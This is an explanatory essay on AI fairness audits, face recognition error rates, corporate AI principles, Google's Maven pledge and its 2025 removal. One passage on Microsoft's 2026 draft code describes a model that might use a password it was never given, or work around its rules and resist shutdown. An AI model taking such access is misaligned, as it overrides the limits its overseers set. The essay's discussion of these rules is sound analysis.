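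The usual test photographs were part of the problem, because they could not have revealed a difference. Buolamwini and Gebru found that 80 and 86 per cent of the people in two standard collections had lighter skin. They built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose because many of their legislators are women. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. They ran the tests in April and May 2017 and found the following error rates.

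| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Companies would be likely to advertise the kind of figure in the last column. Microsoft could have said its software was right almost 94 per cent of the time, although it misclassified one darker-skinned woman in five. Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin type alone would also have hidden much of this disparity. Face++, for example, did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group, but did worse on women, especially darker-skinned women.

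To check whether poorer photographs of the African members explained the results, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African parliament, whose portraits were sharp and consistent and whose members had the widest range of skin types. They found the same pattern, and every face that Microsoft's system misclassified there belonged to a darker-skinned woman. They were more cautious about the cause, suggesting that skin colour might matter in itself or might go along with face shapes and hairstyles that were rare in the companies' training photographs.

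Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, then examined whether the publicity had changed anything. In August 2018 they retested the three companies, which had all released new versions of their systems within seven months of the first audit. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. Error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies, so none could still have been above about 17 per cent, and Microsoft's must have been roughly 3 per cent or less. Amazon's rate was 31.4 per cent and Kairos's was 22.5 per cent.

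This is suggestive evidence that public naming works. If the whole industry had been improving, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too, and they had the same half-year to read the first study. But nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have improved from an even worse start. Buolamwini and Gebru also picked large firms with public product demonstrations rather than choosing companies at random, and such firms may respond faster to any problem. The retest used the same 1,270 faces, so the named companies may have tuned their software to that test. A commentary in Communications of the ACM says the study "does not prove" that the audit caused the changes. But it adds that Microsoft had publicly described changing its training data and testing to even out performance across skin tones and sexes, which makes coincidence less likely in Microsoft's case.

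The retest is firmer evidence that the earlier gaps were not a fixed limit of the technology, since three companies made large improvements in little over a year. The companies could have found the problem themselves by testing their systems on about a thousand photographs.

### Conferences and toolkits

Research on the subject had been growing since 2014, when Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at one of the main machine-learning conferences. By 23 February 2018 the workshop had become a separate conference, and its first proceedings included Buolamwini and Gebru's study. The Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, took on the conference in 2019. It met in Barcelona in 2020 and in Seoul in 2022, by then under the name FAccT. A second conference, on AI, ethics and society, also started in February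 2018, and Raji and Buolamwini published their follow-up there. Company researchers wrote many of the papers at both conferences, so the people measuring discrimination sometimes worked for the companies selling the software, as Gebru did at Microsoft.

Companies turned this research into software. Facebook announced an internal program called Fairness Flow in May 2018. That September, IBM released AI Fairness 360, a free library with more than 70 measures of fairness and about ten methods for improving a system's scores on them. It included ProPublica's COMPAS data for practice. Google released its What-If Tool the same month, and Microsoft later backed a library called Fairlearn. Google researchers also proposed model cards, short documents that report a system's accuracy for different groups.

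A small example shows what these libraries do. Suppose that a firm wants to train a program on its past hiring decisions, and that it hired 20 of 50 female applicants and 30 of 50 male ones. One common measure divides the women's rate by the men's:

0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67.

American regulators have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination since 1978, and the firm's ratio is lower than that. A method called reweighing corrects for the imbalance by weighting the hiring records before a program is trained on them. The firm hired 20 women and 30 men, but would have hired 25 of each if hiring had been unrelated to sex. Each woman hired therefore counts as 25/20, or 1.25 people, and each man hired counts as 25/30, or about 0.83. Rejected women count as less than one person each, and rejected men as more than one. In the weighted records both groups have a hiring rate of 50 per cent,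 so a program trained on them is less likely to favour men. Other methods change the training procedure, or set different cut-offs for different groups after training.

This work is useful and inexpensive, but Chouldechova's result applies to the toolkits as well. When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect program can do well on all 70 measures, so a person has to choose among them. A company may choose badly in good faith, or it can deliberately report whichever measure makes its program look best.

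### What an error rate leaves out

Unlike the firm in the hiring example, which never had to ask why it had turned so many women down, Amazon faced this question with a real system. A program it had trained on its own hiring history to score job applications marked down applicants who mentioned, for instance, coaching a women's soccer team. Amazon's engineers could neutralise the terms they had noticed, but they could not be sure that the program would not penalise others, and Amazon dropped the project.

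*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, which Andrew Selbst and four colleagues presented at the fairness conference in 2019, criticized fairness libraries for leaving out the option of dropping a project. It argued that computer scientists tend to draw the boundary of the problem around the program, when the injustice may lie outside it. A risk score can have whatever statistical properties its designers want and still produce unfair sentences if judges follow it for some defendants and overrule it for others. The paper also warned against assuming that the best solution to a problem will involve technology. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* makes a similar case for public services. It argues that assessors should ask who benefits, how dependent an agency becomes on its supplier, and whether the agency could do without AI. It also proposes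 requiring consultation with affected groups for the most consequential uses.

Correcting an error rate can itself do harm. The simplest way to make face software work better on darker skin is to collect more photographs of people who have it. In 2019 IBM published a collection of about a million faces, intended to make such software fairer, but it had taken the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr without asking the people in them. Later that year the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors gathering face scans for Google had sought out homeless black people in Atlanta and offered them $5 gift cards. Software that works equally well on everyone is also more useful to police who want to identify people at a demonstration. Several companies eventually restricted their sales of face recognition for reasons that better accuracy would not have removed. Buolamwini and Gebru also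 pointed out that software which sorts everybody into male and female takes no account of transgender people, a fault that lowering the error rates in the table above would not fix.

These are good reasons to do more than measure, but weaker reasons not to measure at all. In 2015 Google could treat the Alciné case as a bug, apologise and delete a label, because nobody outside the company knew how widespread the problem was. Microsoft and IBM could not do the same in 2018, because anybody could repeat the test. Having numbers improved the argument over COMPAS, because Chouldechova could then show exactly what a court gives up by choosing one kind of equality over another. Regulators can also act on error rates. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted innocent customers and searched one of them, an 11-year-old girl. When federal regulators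 banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, they cited higher rates of false matches in stores serving mainly black and Asian neighbourhoods, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

### Face recognition in the latest official tests

When the follow-up study came out, Amazon objected, pointing out that guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests how well programs recognise people, and in 2019 it reported that the accuracy of most face recognition programs varied with age, sex or race. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, describes the leading programs as very accurate but says that they generally still make more errors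 for some groups than for others.

Error rates differ between groups mostly in false matches, where a program wrongly matches photographs of two different people. These errors are more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, with some exceptions. They happen even with excellent pictures, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives too few examples of a group in the training data as one possible cause. The gaps between groups are comparatively small for misses, where a program fails to match two photographs of the same person. Misses depend heavily on picture quality, which suffers, for example, when dark skin is poorly lit.

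The size of the gap depends on the program. In one of NIST's examples, searches for East Asian women who were not in the database produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. The database held over three times as many East Asian women, which created more chances for a mistake but explains only a small part of the difference. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. NIST says that some developers have dealt with the problem since 2019. Buyers can therefore avoid most of the problem by choosing carefully, though going by overall accuracy may not be enough.

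False match rates sound negligible until somebody searches a large database. NIST gives an invented case with 20,000 women and 80,000 men on file. The program confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never confuses a woman with a man. Multiplying each rate by the number of people on file gives

women: 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2

men: 80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.008.

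About one in five searches for a woman who isn't on file will return another woman, compared with fewer than one in a hundred searches returning another man for a man who isn't on file, even though four-fifths of the people on file are men.

Patrick Grother, who works on these tests at NIST, said in a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition* (Grother 2026), that a search with a recent leading program will succeed every time if the person is in the database, the photograph on file is not too old and the new picture is decent and unaltered. He listed demographics among the remaining caveats, along with twins and deliberate attacks. Police often set their systems to return a fixed number of the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit is not in the database, every face on the list belongs to someone else, and an officer has to notice that none of them is the culprit.

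Police officers do not always notice when face recognition identifies the wrong person. As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to such mistakes. One of the people arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when she was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

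## The principles companies published

Between 2016 and 2018, Google, Microsoft and IBM each published a principles document, a public list of values or commitments that an organisation says will guide its AI work. All three had released software with the faults described above. OpenAI, which had hardly any products, also published one. By 2019 so many organisations had published these documents that academics were collecting them and counting what was in them.

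### From Nadella's essay to Google's objectives

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was the first to publish principles, in an essay in the online magazine *Slate* in June 2016. He started from Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the science-fiction rules that forbid a robot to harm people, and offered six "musts" for AI and four for people. AI should assist humanity, be transparent, increase efficiency without destroying people's dignity, protect privacy, let people undo unintended harm, and guard against bias. People would need empathy, education, creativity and judgement. Cosmic Log's *Microsoft’s CEO lays out his 10 laws of AI* (2016) connects the essay to Microsoft's growing investment in AI tools and to the argument over whether AI threatened humanity, which Hawking had joined again that week, rather than to Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft had withdrawn Tay three months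 before the essay, within a day of its release, because users had got it to post racist messages.

Some of the principles were fairly specific. TechSmart (2016) quotes Nadella's suggestion that robots working alongside people should take over dangerous jobs such as mining. But he offered his list of suggestions for industry and society to debate, and it did not commit Microsoft to any of them.

Microsoft later wrote its own list of principles, and its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* dates the first draft to 2016 and formal adoption to 2018. The six principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft explained them in *The Future Computed*, a short book published in January 2018 with a foreword by its president, Brad Smith, and its head of AI research, Harry Shum. In the post that introduced the book, the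 company asked how it could make sure that people designed and used AI responsibly, and how AI should be governed. Microsoft kept four of Nadella's themes but replaced assisting humanity and protecting dignity with reliability and inclusiveness. These are easier to turn into engineering requirements, since a tester can measure how often a program fails but not how much it harms people's dignity.

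IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, announced three principles at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2017. IBM would build AI to assist people rather than replace them, be open about where it used AI and what data had gone into it, and help workers learn the skills to use it. The company published a revised set in May 2018, the month the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect and two months after newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The new principles were that AI should augment human intelligence, that data and the insights drawn from it belong to their creator, and that AI must be transparent and explainable. IBM sells mostly to other businesses, and the second principle addressed a worry that a bank or hospital might well have, that IBM would learn from its records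 and sell the results to a competitor. Fairness was not in any of the three headings, although Buolamwini and Gebru had published IBM's error rates three months before.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven objectives for the company's AI and a list of uses it would not pursue in June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against a contract with the Pentagon. The AI was to be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy, uphold scientific standards, and be available for uses that accord with the other six objectives. Pichai called the objectives "concrete standards" that would govern research and business decisions.

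The most concrete part of Google's principles was the test under the first objective, which said Google would proceed where it believed the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks. This is a standard weighing of expected gains against expected harms, and a hospital program that saved its owner money at the patients' expense would arguably pass. Under the seventh objective, Google also promised to consider how easily a customer could adapt a technology to a harmful use, and whether Google was selling a general tool or building something to order. In February 2025, the company replaced all seven objectives with three broader headings on bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration.

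The headings of the four documents of 2018 overlap less than their reputation suggests.

| Heading about | Microsoft | OpenAI | IBM | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Privacy or data | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Safety | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accountability | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The headings reflect what each company was selling and whom it needed to reassure. They are only a rough guide to what the principles cover, since Google, for example, promised explanations of its systems' decisions under accountability.

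### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI was still a non-profit laboratory when it published its Charter in April 2018. It describes the Charter as a strategy refined over two years with comments from people inside and outside the organisation. The Charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promises to use its influence for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power", and says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a duty to put somebody else's interests before one's own, as a trustee must, but humanity can't sue to enforce it as a trust's beneficiaries can.

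OpenAI made an unusual commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

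No other company document of the period contained a promise that could require the company to give up so much. But OpenAI could easily avoid keeping it, because OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was likely enough to succeed. If the rival put its own chances at 60 per cent and OpenAI put them at 40, OpenAI could carry on. The promise also applied only if the rival was ahead. Two laboratories that each believed they were slightly in front would both keep going, so the promise was least likely to apply in a close race, when it was most needed. And it gave OpenAI no reason to slow down if the leading rival was careless.

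In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as protection against bad incentives. The company has since moved away from it. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five new principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) points out that they include nothing about stepping aside.

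The nearest equivalent is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". He presents this as a forecast and names no condition that would trigger a halt. Altman also promises to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he doesn't explain there why the old promise is missing. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, he and his co-founder Greg Brockman accept the need for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and propose a starting point for shared safety standards. Unlike the Charter's clause, shared standards would bind OpenAI's rivals as well as OpenAI.

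### Counting the principles

In the largest early survey, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined 84 documents to see whether all these organisations agreed. Of these documents, 88 per cent were released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain accounted for 34 between them, and no African or South American country had issued any on its own. The researchers coded the wording of each document and grouped the codes under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. Every other principle appeared in fewer than half the documents, including sustainability in 14 and solidarity in 6.

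Journalists and officials have often cited the first five principles as evidence of a global consensus, but Jobin and colleagues found much less agreement about what the words meant. Organisations that favoured transparency wanted to disclose different things, including source code, the use of data, a system's limitations, and the money invested in it. Data-protection offices and non-profit groups mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. When companies wrote about justice, they mentioned fairness and unwanted bias far more than discrimination. The choice of word matters because customers can sue over discrimination, while bias can be a fault in a dataset.

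The counts also depend on how the researchers built the categories. A document qualified for transparency if it mentioned "communication" or "showing", and for justice if it mentioned "plurality" or "remedy". With categories that broad, it is not very surprising that 73 of the 84 documents qualified for transparency. The documents were not independent of each other either. The collection includes three annual reports from the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, two editions of the same guidelines from an engineers' association, and two documents each from Microsoft, IBM and Intel.

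Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and found eight themes. Five closely match the leading principles in the larger survey, and the other three were human control of technology, professional responsibility and the promotion of human values. Fairness appeared in all 36 documents, whereas Jobin and colleagues had found no principle common to their whole collection. This is probably because Fjeld's team chose well-known documents that set out general principles and left out the kind of narrower reports included in the larger survey's 84. More recent documents tended to cover all eight themes, which could mean that their authors were converging on the right answer or that they were drawing on each other's documents.

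Thilo Hagendorff, then at the University of Tübingen, was more interested in what the guidelines left out. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) compared 22 guidelines, recording which of about twenty issues each one raised. Accountability, privacy and fairness appeared in about four-fifths of them. Hagendorff noted that these were the issues for which engineers already had technical solutions or thought they could develop them. Few guidelines dealt with the political abuse of AI, its energy use, industry funding of research, or the badly paid people who label training data.

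In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (2021), Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues looked for disagreement and had the best method for finding it. They started with 224 documents and kept 112, from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019. Two people separately scored each document on 25 topics, giving 0 if a topic was absent, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for substantial treatment, then settled their differences. They also scored how many people had taken part in writing each document and how far it engaged with law.

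Companies covered fewer topics than governments and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), engaged less with law and regulation, and drew on a narrower range of people. They concentrated on problems that seem to have technical solutions, such as biased algorithms and lack of transparency. NGOs had a wider agenda that included accountability and misinformation, and governments emphasised unemployment and economic growth. Schiff and colleagues judged participation only from what each document disclosed, so a company that consulted widely without mentioning it would have scored badly. Companies also tended to publish short lists, and a list of six principles can't cover all 25 topics, even though the scoring counted a single clear sentence on a topic as substantial coverage.

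### What the companies left out

The companies' short lists left out several issues. Google made about 85 per cent of its 2018 revenue from advertising, which depends on collecting data about people and holding their attention, but none of its seven objectives deals with either practice as a business. Microsoft devoted a chapter of its 2018 book to jobs but left them out of its six principles. IBM promised to help workers acquire skills, which puts the burden of adjusting on the workers. Of the four companies, only OpenAI raised concentration of power as a concern, and it had no market power at the time. None of the four promised anything about the pay of the people who label photographs and transcribe speech for training data.

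In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark examined seven high-profile statements of values. They concluded that the organisations behind the statements treated ethics as a matter of good design by experts and rarely asked whether anyone should build a given system. Genus and Stirling made almost the same complaint about responsible innovation.

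Companies have a reasonable answer to part of this. Schiff and colleagues suggest that organisations may have different views of what they are responsible for. A software firm can test its own product for bias, but it can't run an unemployment service, and most people would not want Google to write competition policy. The answer works less well for decisions that only the firm can make, such as what data Google's advertising business collects or what its contractors earn.

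### The comparison with medicine

As lists of AI principles multiplied, Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, then both at Oxford, compared six documents in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019). The documents included the Asilomar principles of 2017 and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an industry-founded body. Floridi and Cowls found 47 principles and sorted them under the four that the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had proposed for medicine in 1979: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. They had to add a fifth, explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for it. Most people cannot tell from a neural network's weights why it made a decision, whereas a patient can ask a doctor to explain one.

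Brent Mittelstadt, also at Oxford, doubted that the resemblance to medical ethics would help. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), he gave four reasons why principles are likely to be less effective in AI than in medicine.

- Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put the patient first. A developer works for a company whose interests may conflict with those of the people its software affects.
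- Medicine has a long professional history, from which doctors have learned what good conduct looks like. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition.
- Hospitals have ways of turning principles into decisions, including ethics committees, clinical guidelines and a large stock of past cases. AI developers have few tested ways of getting from a word like "fairness" to a line of code.
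- A doctor who behaves badly can lose a licence or face a malpractice suit. Software developers need no licence, and harm from an AI system is often hard to trace to anybody.

When a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion, respect for autonomy conflicts with doing good, and the four principles of medical ethics do not determine which should prevail. Courts and hospitals have settled the question over many cases, so a doctor knows that a competent adult's refusal normally stands. Judges using COMPAS scores had no such body of decisions to consult when two kinds of fairness conflicted in the dispute over those scores.

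Carissa Véliz, another Oxford philosopher, was more hopeful about the same history. In *Three Things Digital Ethics Can Learn from Medical Ethics* (2019) she argued that medicine had once been just as negligent and had improved through codes, committees and respect for autonomy, which technology companies could copy. Judges at Nuremberg set out rules for human experiments in 1947, but American public health officials kept studying black men with syphilis in Alabama, while withholding treatment, until 1972. The scandal led to federal rules tied to funding. Véliz is right that a field can change, but this episode supports Mittelstadt's fourth reason, because the Nuremberg rules had existed for 25 years before anybody enforced them in Alabama.

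Elizabeth Seger, in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), largely concedes that principles are a poor starting point for design rules. She thinks their main value is in changing what people in the field expect of themselves and each other. Such a change would eventually answer Mittelstadt's second reason, since a profession's norms have to begin somewhere. Her claim is hard to test, because a cultural effect could take decades and would be difficult to separate from the effect of bad publicity.

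Mittelstadt wanted to keep principles, but he also proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems and holding whole organisations to account, rather than relying on the virtue of individual engineers. Governments can change most of the conditions he described. The conflict between a company's interests and those of other people is harder to change, although private medicine has long operated with a similar conflict.

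### Does reading a code change a decision?

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill of North Carolina State University tested whether seeing a code of ethics changes people's decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios on matters such as collecting users' data, reporting a fault and being honest with a customer. Some participants first saw the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, and the others did not. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any scenario.

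Writers on AI ethics cite the result constantly, sometimes as proof that codes are useless, but the sample was too small to prove that. Suppose the 168 people were split evenly and each answered yes or no, with opinion about equally divided. Researchers usually call a gap between two groups significant only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time, which here means a gap of at least

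1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 84) ≈ 0.15,

or 15 percentage points. A code that changed one decision in twenty could easily have escaped notice, and one decision in twenty would matter a great deal across a company with thousands of engineers. The participants also read the code once, alone, and made imaginary decisions with nothing at stake.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that showing engineers a list of values will noticeably change what they do. Earlier research on business ethics supports the same conclusion. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño, pooled three decades of studies. After controlling for other features of the workplace, it found that having a code of conduct had no detectable effect on unethical choices, but that employees made fewer such choices where the organisation enforced its code.

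### When two principles conflict

A list of equal principles often can't be enforced because it provides no rule for what to do when two of them conflict. For example, a car-loan company that has promised both fairness and privacy needs to know applicants' race to check whether its software treats black and white applicants differently. But collecting that information puts their privacy at risk, since somebody might leak, steal or misuse it. European data-protection law allows organisations to process data on racial origin only under narrow exceptions, and American rules generally stop lenders from asking about race, except for home loans, where they must ask.

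The company might try to satisfy both principles by guessing race from surnames and addresses. Suppose that it really approves 50 per cent of black applicants and 70 per cent of white ones. The ratio is 0.71, well below the 0.8 that American regulators treat as a warning sign in hiring. Of the applicants it guesses to be black, 75 per cent are, and the rest are white. Of those it guesses to be white, 90 per cent are, and the rest are black. If the wrong guesses have nothing to do with who gets a loan, the company will measure these approval rates:

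guessed black: 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 70% = 55%

guessed white: 0.90 × 70% + 0.10 × 50% = 68%.

The measured ratio is 0.81, so the warning sign has disappeared. In practice, wrong guesses about race may well be related to income and therefore to approval. If so, the estimate can be too high or too low. The company has also started to infer the race of people who never disclosed it, which reduces their privacy.

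Airbnb and the European Union have found better compromises between privacy and fairness. In 2020 Airbnb, the home-rental company, began a project in which an outside contractor judged how users' race would appear to others from their photographs and first names. Airbnb analysed the results separately from users' accounts, and users could opt out. It reported that in 2021 guests perceived as white succeeded in 94.1 per cent of their attempts to book, and guests perceived as black in 91.4 per cent. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems process data on race where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards. Both measures give up a limited amount of privacy for a particular gain in fairness, and the companies' 2018 lists gave no guidance on how much to give up.

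### Microsoft's 2026 draft

Microsoft has since written a document that ranks some of its values. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, announced a team to build superintelligence. He said in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability, and that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission". The company published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026), compared with the six headings of 2018.

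Microsoft addressed its 2018 principles to the people who build AI, whereas its later draft code of conduct sets rules for the models' own behaviour. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. For example, if a model needs a password to repair a program and finds one in an old file that nobody has given it permission to use, it should leave the program broken. Under the 2018 principles, an engineer could have argued for using the password on grounds of reliability or for stopping on grounds of security.

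This ranking would not help the car-loan company, because people remain in control whether or not they collect data on race. It covers conflicts between what a model could achieve and what its owners have allowed, which hardly arose with the software of 2018. It is also easier to check than a promise to be fair, because a tester can give a model that old file a thousand times and count how often it uses the password. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training. It plans to use a revised version from 2027, so nobody can yet count how often a model trained on the code follows it.

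## Uses that companies ruled out: weapons and facial recognition

A few companies listed values and also named things they would not do. A refusal is simpler to apply than a promise of fairness and privacy because nobody has to weigh one value against another. It is also easier for outsiders to check, if everyone agrees on what it covers. In 2018, Google refused to build AI for weapons, and in 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited their sales of face recognition. Google has since dropped its refusal, but the limits on face recognition are mostly still in place.

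### Project Maven

The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google joined that September. Its engineers helped train neural networks to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in the footage, so that analysts could go straight to the relevant frames. Google said that the work was for "non-offensive uses only" and that a person would review whatever the software flagged. Many of its employees were not reassured, because what analysts found in the footage could still be used to direct airstrikes.

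Most of Google's staff learned of the contract early in 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a petition asking Sundar Pichai to cancel it and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that dozens of workers resigned in May, though other reports at the time put the number at about a dozen. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

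Giving up Maven cost Google very little. Greene reportedly put the contract at $9 million, less than 0.01 per cent of Google's revenue that year. Leaked emails suggested that managers had hoped for as much as $250 million a year, which would still have been about 0.2 per cent. The data-analysis company Palantir took over the work, and its investment in Maven has since grown to $13 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

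### What the exclusions permitted

Pichai published Google's seven objectives a week after Greene's announcement, and with them a list of four "applications we will not pursue". Google would not design or deploy AI for

- technologies likely to cause "overall harm", although it would accept a material risk of harm where it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks";
- weapons, or anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
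- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The words "principal purpose" rule out a guided missile but not clearly a program that finds trucks in video, since the program's principal purpose is to sort pictures. Google could arguably have signed the Maven contract again under the rule that Maven had prompted. Sorting the pictures could still count as "directly" facilitating injury, but someone would have to decide how close the connection must be to count as direct. Pichai also said that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and veterans' healthcare.

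The surveillance exclusion was weaker still, because governments have never agreed on what surveillance is acceptable, and most of them intercept messages and film streets. Kelleher pointed out that Google did not say which norms it meant, while the United States was rewriting many of them. The wording ruled out spying that nearly every government condemns and left the rest to Google's judgement. The item on overall harm was hardly an exclusion, since it allowed projects with large enough benefits.

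Many technologies are dual use, so they can do both good and harm. Google's seventh objective listed four factors to weigh for such technologies: the technology's purpose and how easily it could be adapted to cause harm, how widely available it already was, the scale of its effects, and whether Google was selling a general tool or custom work.

Reviewers who agreed on the facts about Maven could apply these factors and still reach different decisions, because Google did not weight the factors or set a threshold. The project's purpose was analysis, but the analysis was close to targeting. Google built the system partly from TensorFlow, machine-learning software that anyone could download free. The scale was large, and engineers were adapting the software for one customer. Two of the factors can also produce odd results. The reason not to sell a dangerous technology weakens as the technology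 becomes more common, and a general tool looks better than a custom one, although its seller knows less about what the customer will do with it.

The list had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some required certifications. But in 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud services to the Israeli state. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the contract barred both companies from denying their services to particular government bodies. Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at sensitive military work. Even so, a company that has given up the right to cut off a customer has few ways to enforce a list of forbidden uses. In December 2022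 Google also won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

### The end of the list

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies had published shared principles. They also wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Companies that shared the democracies' values, they argued, should work with them to protect people, promote growth and support "national security".

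Google's post never mentions the promises on weapons and surveillance. When AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the agency to the post (*Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). The frameworks Google cited do not ban AI weapons, although shared standards might justify dropping rules that other bodies now cover. Of the reasons Google gave, only competition and national security support selling to armed forces.

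Google kept some of the 2018 text. It still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, to check that benefits "substantially outweigh" risks, and to consider whether a customer wanted custom work or widely available technology. This helps to explain why Hassabis said "Nothing's changed about our principles" in a later interview, which Alex Turner, a former research scientist at the laboratory, quotes. Hassabis said the fundamental thing had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

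He was right that this test was in the original document. But in 2018 Google also said it would not build weapons whose principal purpose was to injure people, however large the benefits, and it dropped that commitment in 2025. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) argues that a promise to weigh benefits against harms isn't a principle, because a principle is meant to stop people from talking themselves out of it later.

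Hassabis has said that the terms on which Google bought DeepMind in 2014 barred the use of DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence work. In 2018 DeepMind, its founders, including Hassabis, and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge went further than the 2015 open letter, which had asked governments for a ban, because it committed the signatories themselves.

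### The classified contract

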